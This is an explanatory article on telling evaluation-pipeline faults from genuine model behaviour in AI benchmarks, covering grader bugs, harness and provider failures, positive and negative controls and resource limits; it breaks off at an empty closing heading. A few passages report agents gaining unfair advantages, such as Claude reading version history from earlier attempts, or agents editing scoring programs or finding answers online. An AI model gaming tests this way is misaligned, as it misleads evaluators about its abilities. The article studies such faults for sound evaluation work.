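# Telling measurement failure from model behaviour in automated AI evaluations

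## What an evaluation score depends on

In an automated evaluation, software gives an AI model a set of tasks, collects its outputs and scores each one, without a person marking every answer. The average score is then reported in a paper or on a leaderboard, or used in a decision about release. A *benchmark* is a published set of such tasks with a rule for scoring them. A surprisingly high or low average may come from the model's behaviour or from a fault in running or scoring the tasks, and it is often impossible to tell which from the average alone.

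A break of this kind can be very small. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied how readily small language models drop a right answer when a user objects to it. They put general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then challenged each answer. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the replies and gave each one of four verdicts: CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The first graded run of their pilot produced 190 verdicts of CORRECT, 10 of RETRACTED and none of INCORRECT or UNCLEAR. The model's measured accuracy before any challenge was 100%.

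Neither result could be true. Aamir and Bin Adil had read transcripts in which the model settled on a wrong answer, so the count for INCORRECT could not be zero. A model of this size also does not know the answer to every trivia question, and it got 46.6% right when they later screened a pool of 300. The error was in the code that read the verdicts, which looked for the string CORRECT before it looked for INCORRECT. Because the word INCORRECT contains the word CORRECT, the code recorded every adverse verdict as favourable. Aamir and Bin Adil changed the code to match whole words and to test for INCORRECT first, then regraded the saved transcripts without rerunning the model.

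The bug also raised the model's accuracy to 100% and lowered to zero the rate at which the model switched to a wrong answer, which was the quantity under study. In the main run, after the bug was fixed, the model switched in 41.8% of the cases it had first answered correctly. The authors caught the bug because the numbers were absurd for that model. A perfect trivia score would have been believable for a much larger model, and the faulty results might well have been published.

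The *evaluation pipeline* is everything from the task and prompt, through the model, its environment and the grader, to the reported score. A *measurement failure* is a wrong or missing score caused by the pipeline rather than by the quality of the output. *Genuine behaviour* is what the model did under the conditions the evaluation claims to test. Whether a result is a measurement failure can therefore depend on what the evaluation claims to test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cap on the amount of text a model may use. A cap that halts the model halfway spoils the measurement if the benchmark claims to measure general skill at cyberattacks, but the halt is part of the result if the benchmark claims to measure that model under that cap.

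### One task, from prompt to score

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the score of a model *m* as a chain of functions, each working on what the one before it produced:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

Here D is the dataset, P the prompt, I the procedure that runs the model, E the extraction and scoring of answers, and A the aggregation into one number. An error at any stage carries through the later stages into the final percentage. The formula fits sets of questions, but an *agent*, a model that uses tools over many steps, also needs an environment to act in.

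In an invented task, such an agent receives a folder with the code and data of a scientific study. It has to run the code and report the accuracy the code prints. The right answer is 96.124991.

The *task* is the instruction plus the criterion for success. If success requires something the instruction omits, or the reference answer is wrong, strong and weak models fail alike. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a frontier model's pass rate of zero over many attempts is most often a sign of a broken task. Some faults are harder to spot. Anthropic recounts that METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found tasks in its own benchmark that told agents to reach a stated threshold but were graded on exceeding it. Agents that followed the instruction scored worse than agents that ignored it, so the models were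 ranked wrongly, even though no single score looked odd.

A score also depends on the *harness*, the software that prompts the model, gives it tools, runs the task and collects the output. Many authors call the part wrapped around the model a scaffold. CyberMetric, one of eight cybersecurity benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, asks for answers in a fixed format, using a template that contains a literal placeholder. Four of the ten models they tested failed to follow the template. Two returned mostly empty outputs, one copied the placeholder, and one continued writing the instructions instead of answering. In a table of results, these formatting failures would look like a lack of security knowledge.

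Evaluators usually reach a large model through a provider's interface, so they test a *served model*, meaning the trained model together with the provider's software, limits and faults. SecEval, another of the audited benchmarks, limits each answer to five tokens (words or pieces of words). Berriche and colleagues reached GPT-5.4 through a cloud service that accepts no limit below 16 tokens, so the service rejected every request. The scoring code then searched the error messages for answer letters and found a few by accident, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

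Most provider faults are partial. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, sent the same questions to the same open models through different providers. Some requests were rejected because they were sent too fast, some replies were empty, and others were cut off before the limit Epoch AI had requested. To see how much the provider mattered, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For its regular published scores, it normally resolves such errors first. These faults lower the score moderately with some providers and not with others.

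The *environment* is the machine, files and programs the agent acts on. If a package that the study's code needs is missing, our agent cannot run the code and fails. Leftovers from earlier attempts can instead help the agent. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history from previous attempts. Environment faults also tend to affect many tasks at once, as when a memory shortage causes a cluster of failures. Error bars that treat each task as an independent trial will then understate the uncertainty.

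Our agent now writes a closing paragraph saying that the accuracy is 96.12, averaged over 5 runs. *Answer extraction* is the step that pulls the answer out of this text, and an extractor that takes the last number will return 5. Real extractors make similar mistakes. For one task in CTI-Bench, the prompt asks for a severity code on the final line of the reply, but the released software takes the last such code anywhere in the text. Berriche and colleagues found that the two rules disagree in 30.4% of the cases where at least one of them finds a code. Extraction faults do not always lower a score. In *ArrivalBench* (2026), a test of data-processing programs written by models, the parser rejected any script that opened with a comment line. The harness recorded four such results as "no program produced" and left them out, which hid the silent errors that the benchmark is meant to count.

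A *grader* turns an output into a score. It can be a test suite, a string match, a person or a language model, which in this role is called an *automated judge*. A grader that requires 96.124991 will fail an agent that correctly extracts 96.12. Anthropic reports this fault in CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing research results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it, then 95% after a researcher at the company fixed the rigid grading and some ambiguous or unrepeatable tasks, and moved the model to a less restrictive scaffold. The 53-point gain can't all be attributed to the grader, because changing the scaffold also changes the test. Kirgis and colleagues put the underestimate from over-strict grading at 17%.

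Loose matching can also pass wrong answers. Aamir and Bin Adil give the example of the reply "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", which string matching marks as correct because it contains the right answer, Mars. Compared with their automated judge, string matching understated how often the two models they studied gave in to the user by about 18 and 24 percentage points.

*Aggregation* combines the separate results into one number, and the most important choice is what to divide by. On a CTI-Bench task about the root causes of software vulnerabilities, the extractor could read only two of the model Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The benchmark excludes unreadable answers from the denominator, so the score is 100%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions would make it 0.2%. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with a common harness and a more tolerant extractor, Gemma-4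 scored 70.9%, so neither earlier score was close to measuring the model's performance.

Kirgis and colleagues sort the faults that other evaluators have documented into those that inflate scores and those that deflate them, and both lists are long. Faults that deflate scores include broken tools and refusals counted as failures. Those that inflate scores include benchmark answers that an agent can find online and scoring programs that it can edit. These last two can involve both model behaviour and measurement failure, as defined above. If an agent rewrites the scoring program, that is real behaviour and may be the most important finding of the evaluation, but the resulting pass is still a measurement failure because the output does not show the skill that the score is meant to measure. Developers have more reason to look for bugs that lower their models' scores than for bugs that raise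 them.

A sound pipeline can also measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for *construct validity*, meaning whether each one's tasks and metrics support the claims its creators make. A multiple-choice test of medical knowledge may run without errors and still be weak evidence of how a model would treat patients. The fault there is in how the score is interpreted, whereas a measurement failure happens earlier, when the score is produced, and reinterpreting the score can't fix it.

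### Pass, fail, and two other outcomes

Most pipelines store one of two values for each task. Four are needed.

When the pipeline works, an output that meets the criterion is a *valid pass* and one that misses it is a *valid fail*. An *invalid run* supports neither result because the request never reached the model, the environment could not run the code, or the grader never started. The outcome is *not yet known* when a score exists but nobody has evidence on whether the pipeline worked for that task.

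The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, shows the effect of having no separate value for invalid runs. In one of its tests, agents change flight bookings for a simulated customer, and the grader starts only when the conversation formally ends. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that a general-purpose agent often ended its conversations in a way that did not trigger the grader. The grader ran on 51% of that agent's conversations, against 98% for an agent built for the benchmark, and the software stored ungraded conversations as zeros. On the 41 tasks that involve the booking database, the general-purpose agent trailed by 13 points, which a reader could easily have attributed to its not being specialised for the benchmark. When Liu graded the ungraded conversations by the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose agent's accuracy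 rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the gap closed.

Not all of that rise reflects skill, because most of it came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change to a booking, the score rose only from 0.28 to 0.33, but the evidence there is firm because each of the 23 newly passing conversations contained the required change. The skipped runs were invalid until they were graded, when they became valid passes or valid fails. Liu could grade them only because the leaderboard had published its records. Until then, readers should have treated the general agent's score as not yet known, but nothing on the page gave them a reason to, since a skipped grade returns a zero, which, as Liu observes, looks like a failure.

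The difference between a valid fail and an invalid run sometimes depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. Gemma-4's 998 unreadable answers would be valid fails if the benchmark were meant to test whether a model can follow a format. Berriche and colleagues checked the stated aims of all eight of their benchmarks and found that none aims to test this, so those answers are invalid runs. Published results rarely give readers enough information to tell the two apart. *Rollout Cards* (2026) audited 50 popular training and evaluation repositories and found none that reports, next to its headline scores, how many runs failed, crashed or dropped out.

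### A fall from 70% to 50%

In an invented case, a team tests its model on 400 tasks and has an automated judge mark each output as a pass or a fail. In one month, 280 outputs pass (70%). The team then moves to a new version of the model, and in the same week the judge's provider replaces the judge with a newer version. On the next run, 200 pass (50%). The team has kept the outputs of both runs and can still call the old judge.

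Chance is the easiest explanation to assess. If the tasks were independent draws, the standard error of the difference between the two rates would be √(0.7 × 0.3/400 + 0.5 × 0.5/400), or about 3.4 percentage points, and the 20-point fall is nearly six times that. If chance were the cause, we would also expect a repeat of the new run to score well above 50%. However, an outage in the middle of the run would violate the assumption of independence.

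To distinguish between the other explanations, the team can have each judge score the other run's outputs and have a person read the new failures.

| Explanation | Old outputs, new judge | New outputs, old judge | In the new failures, a reader finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model's answers are worse | about 70% | about 50% | wrong answers |
| The new judge is stricter | about 50% | about 70% | answers that the old judge would have passed |
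| The software misreads the new judge's verdicts | about 50% | about 70% | verdicts of "pass" stored as fails |
| Requests failed or replies broke off in the new run | about 70% | about 50% | empty or unfinished replies |
| The new judge mishandles the new model's style | about 70% | about 70% | sound answers in an unfamiliar form |

A worse model and a broken connection produce the same scores in both middle columns, so distinguishing them requires reading the outputs. Those scores also don't distinguish a stricter judge from a misread verdict.

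The team could also check the judge alone. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. The product under test never touches those items, so the judge's scores on them should stay the same if the model has got worse, but shift away from the human labels if the judge has become stricter.

A newer judge can be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces, so the team cannot assume that the change of judge explains the fall. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma model was stricter on a small set that included purpose-built test items, but on the wider pool the difference could have been zero. The newer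 Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Three pairs are too few to show what judges usually do. If the team's new judge is more lenient, the model's score would have fallen by more than 20 points under the old one.

The fall could have more than one cause. If a change in the model lowered the score by ten points and a change in the judge lowered it by another ten, the result would also be 50%, and both crossed scores in the table would be near 60%.

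## What a control can and cannot show

When the invented team's pass rate fell from 70% to 50%, the team could not tell from the two averages whether the judge was scoring correctly, because nobody knew which of the new outputs deserved to pass. A control avoids this problem because it is a case run through the pipeline whose correct score the team already knows. A *positive control* is known to deserve a pass, or to contain the effect under study. A *negative control* is known to deserve a fail, or to lack the effect. Either control passes when the pipeline returns the correct score, so a negative control passes when the pipeline marks a bad output as a fail.

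| Positive control | Negative control | Likely state of the pipeline | Consequence for real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | It separates clearly good outputs from clearly bad ones | High and low scores both become more credible |
| passes | fails | It is too lenient, or passes everything | A pass means little, but a fail may be sound |
| fails | passes | It is too strict, or fails everything | A fail means little, but a pass may be sound |
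| fails | fails | Its verdicts are reversed, or unrelated to the outputs | Neither score means anything |

A team needs both positive and negative controls because a pipeline that passes everything will get every positive control right, however many the team runs. In Aamir and Bin Adil's pilot, the code read INCORRECT as CORRECT. It would have marked a hundred right answers correctly, but a single wrong answer would have exposed the fault. If a grader never starts and the score is left at zero, every negative control will come out right. Positive controls test *sensitivity*, the share of good outputs that a grader passes, and negative controls test *specificity*, the share of bad outputs that it fails.

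*PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work with simulated people, uses a program to check the format of an agent's handoff message. Its developers tested the program on 133 purpose-built cases. It accepted all 30 valid messages, rejected all 93 invalid ones, and returned "Unresolved" for the ten cases with missing evidence. Some cases test the exact limit of a rule. For example, a message of 180 words must pass and one of 181 must fail. The valid messages include truthful reports of failure, which a format checker ought to accept. The ten unresolved cases are also useful because a checker with only two verdicts would have had to count missing evidence as a pass or a fail.

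### How far one control moves the odds

A control can fail on a sound pipeline, for instance because someone mislabelled the control case, and it can pass on a faulty one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the chance of a fault somewhere in the pipeline is 0.2 before the team runs the control. The control passes 98% of the time on a sound pipeline and 30% of the time on a faulty one. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of a fault after each result:

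P(fault | control fails) = (0.2 × 0.70) / (0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.140 / 0.156 ≈ 0.90

P(fault | control passes) = (0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.98) = 0.060 / 0.844 ≈ 0.07

With these numbers, a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. A faulty pipeline is 35 times as likely as a sound one to fail the control, but a sound pipeline is only about 3.3 times as likely as a faulty one to pass it. Roughly one in fourteen pipelines that pass still has a fault.

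Both answers also depend on how likely a fault seemed before the control was run. For a pipeline that has run without trouble for months, the team might put the chance of a fault at 0.02, and a failed control would then raise it only to 0.42. A mistake in the control itself would be a slightly more likely explanation. If a small model gets a perfect trivia score, the team might put the chance of a fault at 0.6 before running a control. A pass would then lower it only to 0.31, which is still too high to justify publishing the score.

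Running the same control again usually adds little. A fault that the control can't detect the first time will usually go undetected the second time too, so the chance of a fault stays near 0.07. If a second control had the same pass rates but its misses were independent of the first's, two passes would lower the chance of a fault from 0.2 to about 0.02. A team therefore gains more from a control that could catch a different fault. The 30% figure is the hardest of the three to know, and a team can estimate it only by breaking the pipeline on purpose and counting how often the control detects the fault.

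### What a passed control leaves untested

A control tests only the components it shares with the real measurement. Feeding a prepared answer straight to the extractor tests extraction, grading and aggregation, but not the prompt, the harness or the connection to the model. Such a control would have passed in the SecEval test even while the cloud service was rejecting every request. Similarly, *PersonaCodeBench* states that the 133 cases for its checker establish that it enforces the format, but do not validate the truth of anything a message claims.

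A control has to use the same components as the tested model and take the same route through them. On the flight-booking test that Liu examined, conversations with the agent built for the benchmark nearly always ended in the way that triggers grading. If a team had used that agent as its positive control, the grader would have appeared to work.

Narrow controls do have the advantage that their failures are easier to trace. For instance, a change in the scores on Li's fixed set of labelled items points to the judge. A control that runs the whole chain covers more faults, but its failure gives little indication of which part is at fault.

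A control's difficulty matters as much as its coverage. A judge that rejects gibberish may still accept a fluent answer with one wrong figure in it. Similarly, an experiment that compares models may detect the large difference in a control but usually miss the small difference that the team cares about. Suppose two models score around 70% on 400 tasks, and that we can treat the tasks as independent draws. A control model that scores 30% would be about twelve standard errors below them, which is easy to detect. A true difference of three points between the two models would reach the usual 5% significance level in only about 15% of experiments.

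The number of control cases also limits what a control can show. In *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026), which tests a system for running AI personas, automated evaluators must pass an admission check before they rate anything. The check uses ten control pairs with deliberately inserted errors, such as invented evidence identifiers and events in an impossible order. Ten cases are enough to exclude an evaluator that is guessing, but they can't show much more, because an evaluator that catches 80% of such errors would still get all ten right about one time in nine.

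Sometimes a test cannot produce a significant result, whatever the model does. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) reports on a panel of simulated people in which one persona's cooperation rate rose from 0.333 to 0.750 when the experimenters changed a setting. Because that persona was one of many candidates, a reanalysis had to correct for the search among them. Under the conservative version of the correction, the smallest possible p-value was about 0.075, so the reanalysis could not have reached 0.05 however the personas behaved. The paper therefore does not treat its null result as an adequately powered disconfirmation.

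A positive control can also show that an instrument cannot detect what it is meant to measure. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, looked for where a language model represents its decision to refuse a request. One instrument takes a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and measures how much of it lies within a set of three directions linked to moral content. A low score would normally suggest that refusal has little to do with moral content.

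As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson scored moral directions that had been left out when building the moral set. In one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47 at the point where refusal is determined. Random directions, drawn to match the spread of the model's activations, had a 95th percentile of 0.557. Because known moral directions scored below that threshold, a low score for refusal would not have shown that refusal was outside the moral set.

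This happens because the activations at that position vary in only about 14.7 effective dimensions, so a random direction overlaps any set of three directions by roughly √(3/14.7), or 0.45. The measurement therefore could not distinguish a direction that belongs to the set from one that doesn't. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that it is invalid at that position and instead uses the angle between two decision directions there, which does not depend on this comparison.

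In Qwen2.5-7B, the random directions failed as a control. A single dimension carried 59% of the variance at the position tested, and nearly all the random directions lined up with it. Their 95th percentile rose to 0.92, which hardly anything could have exceeded. Reblitz-Richardson recommends rescaling the dimensions to equal variance, calibrating each instrument against positive controls of graded strength, and calculating statistical power before using computing time. For a benchmark, these controls could be planted errors that range from glaring to about the size of the effect the team hopes to find. The evidence comes from four models in a single research programme, and each fault appeared in only one or two of them, so it is unknown how common such faults are elsewhere.

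### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

The refusal instrument lacked what medical researchers call *assay sensitivity*. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines this as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The document is the American edition of ICH E10, a guideline written by an international conference of drug regulators and companies.

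Suppose a trial randomly assigns patients to a new drug, a drug already known to work, or a placebo, and the new drug does no better than the placebo. If the known drug does beat the placebo, researchers call this a *negative trial*. The trial was evidently able to detect a working drug, so the result counts against the new one. If the known drug doesn't beat the placebo either, they call it a *failed trial*. The trial hasn't shown that it can detect a working drug, so the new drug's poor result isn't evidence that it is useless.

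The new drug may also beat the placebo when the known drug does not. Under the guideline, finding one treatment superior to another is itself proof of assay sensitivity, so the new drug's success can be accepted. This is the third row of the table above, where a positive control fails but a pass may still be sound.

Failed trials are not rare, and they can happen even with good drugs and careful doctors. The FDA guideline lists depression, anxiety, angina and seasonal allergies among the conditions in which proven drugs do not regularly outperform a placebo, because patients on placebo improve a lot or the drug's effect is small or variable. Missed doses and wrong diagnoses further reduce the difference between drug and placebo.

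A sponsor who wants to show that a drug works has a strong incentive to run a careful trial, because most mistakes make success less likely. The incentive is weaker when the aim is to show that two treatments are about equally good, because many of the same mistakes make the treatments look alike. Safety claims have the same problem. If a side effect is about as common in the drug group as in the placebo group, we can conclude that the drug does not cause it only if we know that the trial would have detected such an effect. The guideline says that such a trial should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause the side effect.

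The same argument applies to evaluations in which a low score is good news. If a developer reports that its model could not carry out a cyberattack, a broken tool in the harness would have produced the same result, and the developer has less reason to look for that fault than for a bug that lowers a coding score. The counterpart of the known drug is a model or scripted attack that succeeds on the same tasks in the same environment. Without one, the evaluation has the same weakness as a trial that compares a new drug only with a placebo.

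When a trial has no placebo group, the guideline allows researchers to infer assay sensitivity from similar past trials that regularly detected the effect, if the new trial follows their design and was conducted soundly. An evaluation team makes the same inference when it trusts last month's controls, but the inference is no longer valid once the provider replaces the judge.

EFSPI (2024), a federation of statisticians in the drug industry, listed the interpretation of assay sensitivity among the points that E10 left unclear. One difficulty is that the definition reads as if assay sensitivity were a yes-or-no property, but a trial large enough to detect a strong drug may be too small to detect a weak one. As with the easy control discussed earlier, the known drug's effect has to be about as large as the effect researchers hope to find in the new drug.

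*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) records failed measurements separately from negative results. The study tests whether two language models build more similar programs from a psychological theory when it is written as labelled instructions rather than as prose. Each of its two stages had 13 validity gates, which could mark the stage INVALID, and a separate set of 27 scientific criteria, which could return NOT_SUPPORTED. The first stage passed every gate but met only a few of the criteria, so its null result counts as a negative result.

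The second stage passed 12 gates but failed the one that required a single attempt at every run. A check of some stored timestamp files had timed out, and Panossian had to repeat three runs, so the software recorded the stage as INVALID. Panossian argues that the data are sound because all 320 samples were complete and the timeout came before the software had read any of them, and reports this stage as NOT_SUPPORTED too. That seems right, but complete data do not establish that the measure would have registered a difference between the two formats if there had been one. In a trial, the known drug also provides that kind of evidence.

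### The experimenter's regress

The discussion so far assumes that somebody knows the right score for the control. In research on something new, the right score may itself be in dispute. The sociologist Harry Collins built a general argument on this difficulty, which he named the *experimenter's regress* in his book *Changing Order* (1985). Collins (2016), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, traces the argument to a 1975 paper. Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, summarizes it: a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus produces, and a good apparatus is one that produces the correct outcome.

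Collins's main case is the search for gravitational waves. The physicist Joseph Weber built detectors from large aluminium bars, which should vibrate when a wave passes, and reported signals. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Their results counted against Weber only if their detectors worked, and the obvious test of a working detector was whether it picked up gravitational waves. People could therefore conclude that either Weber's detectors or the others were poor, depending on whether they believed in the waves he reported.

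The philosopher and historian of physics Allan Franklin replied that physicists can calibrate. They sent electrostatic pulses into the bars and checked that the detectors registered them. The pulses served as a positive control, and physicists could use them without first deciding whether gravitational waves of that strength existed. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, describes Franklin as holding that calibration validates how a result came about independently of how anyone interprets it.

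Collins replies that calibration need not have ended the argument, because one could dispute whether the bar responds to an electrostatic pulse in the same way as to a gravitational wave. He thinks Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the pulses as a fair test. Weber could even have rejected calibrations that used the gravitational pull of a moving mass, by arguing that a mass close to the bar does not act on it as a wave from a distant source would. Collins adds that he never claimed that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

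According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin regards the gravity-wave experiment as not at all typical of physics. A case from Collins's own work suggests the same. He studied attempts to build a type of laser, and wrote that nobody involved was ever in doubt about whether a laser was working.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Collins is right that a determined sceptic can always reject a calibration. But the sceptic then has to propose a difference between the stand-in and the real thing, and others can often test whether that difference matters. The room for argument depends on the measurement. A trivia question or a program that has to run is like the laser, since anyone can check the answer without trusting the grader. A test for hidden intentions in a model is closer to the gravitational-wave case. Researchers may have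 to create the positive control themselves by training a model to have such an intention, and a critic can fairly ask whether a planted intention resembles one that arose by itself.

### A checkpoint that passed one control and failed the other

Experiments that edit a model's activations need random edits of the same size as a negative control, because almost any large enough edit will change the output. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) altered the part of a model's activations that seemed to carry which country a question was about. For each alteration, they also made eight random ones of exactly the same size. An effect could count as specific to the country only if it was larger than the effect of the random changes. An edit can also wrongly appear to have no effect. In the usual 16-bit number format, some of their edits rounded to zero, which would have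 left the model unaltered, so they switched to 32 bits and checked that the change was present.

In the work of Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, a random control decided whether a result meant anything at all. They study language models that play simulated people. Telling a model that its character likes risk should change the character's choices about risk, but it also shifts unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case. To find out which activations carry this unwanted shift, they erased four directions at a time from the later layers of the model:

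h → h − UUᵀ(h − h_ref)

Here h is the activation, U holds the four directions, and h_ref is the activation in a reference run without the persona information. The formula replaces h with h_ref along those four directions and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Ren and colleagues then measured how much of the unwanted shift this removed and how much of the intended effect on risky choices remained.

The positive control erased the persona's own four strongest directions, which should remove the shift. The random control erased four random directions, which should have no effect. The procedure was run on five main models and then on four held-out models that had not been used to develop it, including the checkpoint Gemma-4-31B-IT.

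| Directions erased | Five main models: shift removed | Five main models: intended effect kept | Gemma-4: shift removed | Gemma-4: intended effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The persona's own | 0.97 to 1.03 | 0.07 to 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Random | up to 0.01 | 0.97 or more | 0.85 | −0.49 |
| Those of unrelated personas | up to 0.18 | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Those built to spare the intended effect | 0.56 to 0.86 | 0.91 to 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.97 |

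Gemma-4 passes the positive control perfectly, but erasing random directions also removes 85% of the shift and reverses the intended effect. The procedure appears to damage this model whichever directions it erases, so passing the positive control is not evidence that the persona's own directions matter.

The last row shows how badly the positive control alone could have misled. In Gemma-4, erasing directions built to spare the intended effect removed the whole shift, the largest removal among the nine models in that test, and kept 97% of the intended effect. But erasing random directions also removed most of the shift, so nobody can credit the chosen directions with removing it. Without that comparison, this would have looked like the cleanest result in the study. The 97% is still hard to attribute to general damage, since random erasure severely damaged the intended effect.

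Ren and colleagues disclose that they added the random-control check after the Gemma-4 run. A check added after seeing the results deserves suspicion, because researchers could use it to drop an inconvenient model. There is little reason for suspicion here. Gemma-4 also exceeded a limit on side effects that the team had set beforehand, scoring 0.277 against a maximum of 0.15. Its other estimates met the thresholds set in advance, so the team gave up an otherwise favourable result by leaving the model out.

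A failed negative control can have a milder explanation, as it did in GPT-OSS-20B, another of the held-out models. Erasing the directions of unrelated personas, such as a punctual one, removed 65% of the shift in that model, but erasing random directions removed only 1%, so the procedure was not damaging the model at large. Ren and colleagues explain that the unrelated personas' directions overlap with the ones that carry the shift. If so, this control had some of the effect it was supposed to lack. They kept GPT-OSS-20B in the count and report that the finding held in three of the four held-out models. They call the Gemma-4 result uninterpretable rather than a failure to replicate, and leave its estimates in the table with a mark beside the name.

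## Faults in the environment, the harness and the tests

To choose useful controls, a team needs to know what tends to break and how far each fault can move a score. Apart from errors by automated judges, the faults evaluators have measured are in the machine an agent works on, the software between the model and the task, the code that stores the score, and the tests that decide whether the work passes.

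### Memory limits and tasks that no longer run

Anthropic runs Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, on a cluster of cloud machines. Each attempt runs in a *container*, an isolated share of a machine with its own files and programs. While setting up the cluster, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their scores did not match the official leaderboard. They also saw up to 6% of tasks fail because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

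Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the mismatch between the company's Terminal-Bench scores and the official leaderboard to resource limits. The software that runs a container takes one figure for the memory it reserves and another for the level at which it kills the container. Anthropic's cluster used Terminal-Bench's recommended memory for each task as both figures, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The official leaderboard runs on a service that tolerates such spikes.

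Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap, while keeping the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same.

| Resource limit | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| none | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

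Between 1x and 3x, the error rate fell by 3.7 points but the score hardly changed. Anthropic's explanation is that most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway, because the agent was still exploring when it hit the limit and wasn't heading towards a correct solution. This is plausible, since an agent that has no clear approach may well try more things and use more memory than one that does.

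The scores alone can't confirm this. If the p-value compares the two ends of that range, the standard error of the difference is a little over 2 points, so even if every avoided crash had become a pass, the resulting gain of 3.7 points would have been hard to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's observation of what the agents were doing when they crashed is better evidence.

Above 3x, the error rate fell by only 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4 points. Avoided crashes can account for at most 1.6 points of that rise, so the rest must come from attempts that had failed at 3x without crashing. With more resources, the agent could install large software packages, start resource-heavy subprocesses and run memory-intensive test suites.

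One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the standard Python toolkit for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the installation uses up the memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed whether the limit is tight or generous. The task therefore tests thrift under a tight limit and skill with heavy tools under a generous one. Both are reasonable things to test, but readers can't tell which one a score reflects if it is published without the resource limit.

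A team can check for this fault by running the same model on the same tasks at two limits. Anthropic recommends setting the reserved amount and the kill level separately, and choosing the kill level so that scores at the two levels are within noise of each other. For Terminal-Bench, it suggests a kill level of three times the recommended amount. However, "within noise" is a weak standard when a team runs few tasks, because almost any pair of limits will meet it. It would be safer to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable and to run enough attempts to rule out a larger one.

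The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in real Python projects. Anthropic raised the memory to as much as five times the baseline on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points. A single run could not have shown this rise, because scores differ by more than that from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark, and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. This variation is the benchmark's *noise floor*, which is how much a measurement varies when nothing being measured has changed.

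Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation, but it does not remove the effect of a memory limit, which pushes every run in the same direction. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until they know that the configurations match. It has also seen pass rates drift with the time of day, probably because the provider's response times vary with traffic, but it has not measured that effect.

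Some tasks do not run reliably on a given evaluator's machines, for instance because their tests need network access. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks as unreliable. The omission probably matters little. Leaving out the same tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%, and the most it could change any model's score is 3.2 points.

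A task can also stop working after its release. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined OSWorld, in which agents operate ordinary computer programs. In the section that uses the Chrome browser, 13 of the 46 tasks had broken because live websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions, while the grader still looked for the old page elements. They estimated that this lowered one leading agent's score by 28 percentage points. Since 13 of 46 is 28%, the loss could be that large only if the agent would have passed every broken task had it worked, so the figure is best read as a maximum.

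Zhu and colleagues recommend writing an automatic solver for each task, a script that carries out a known correct solution. The script is a positive control for the environment. A team can rerun it before each evaluation. If a website change has broken the task, the script will fail, and the team will know not to blame the model.

### Harnesses and providers

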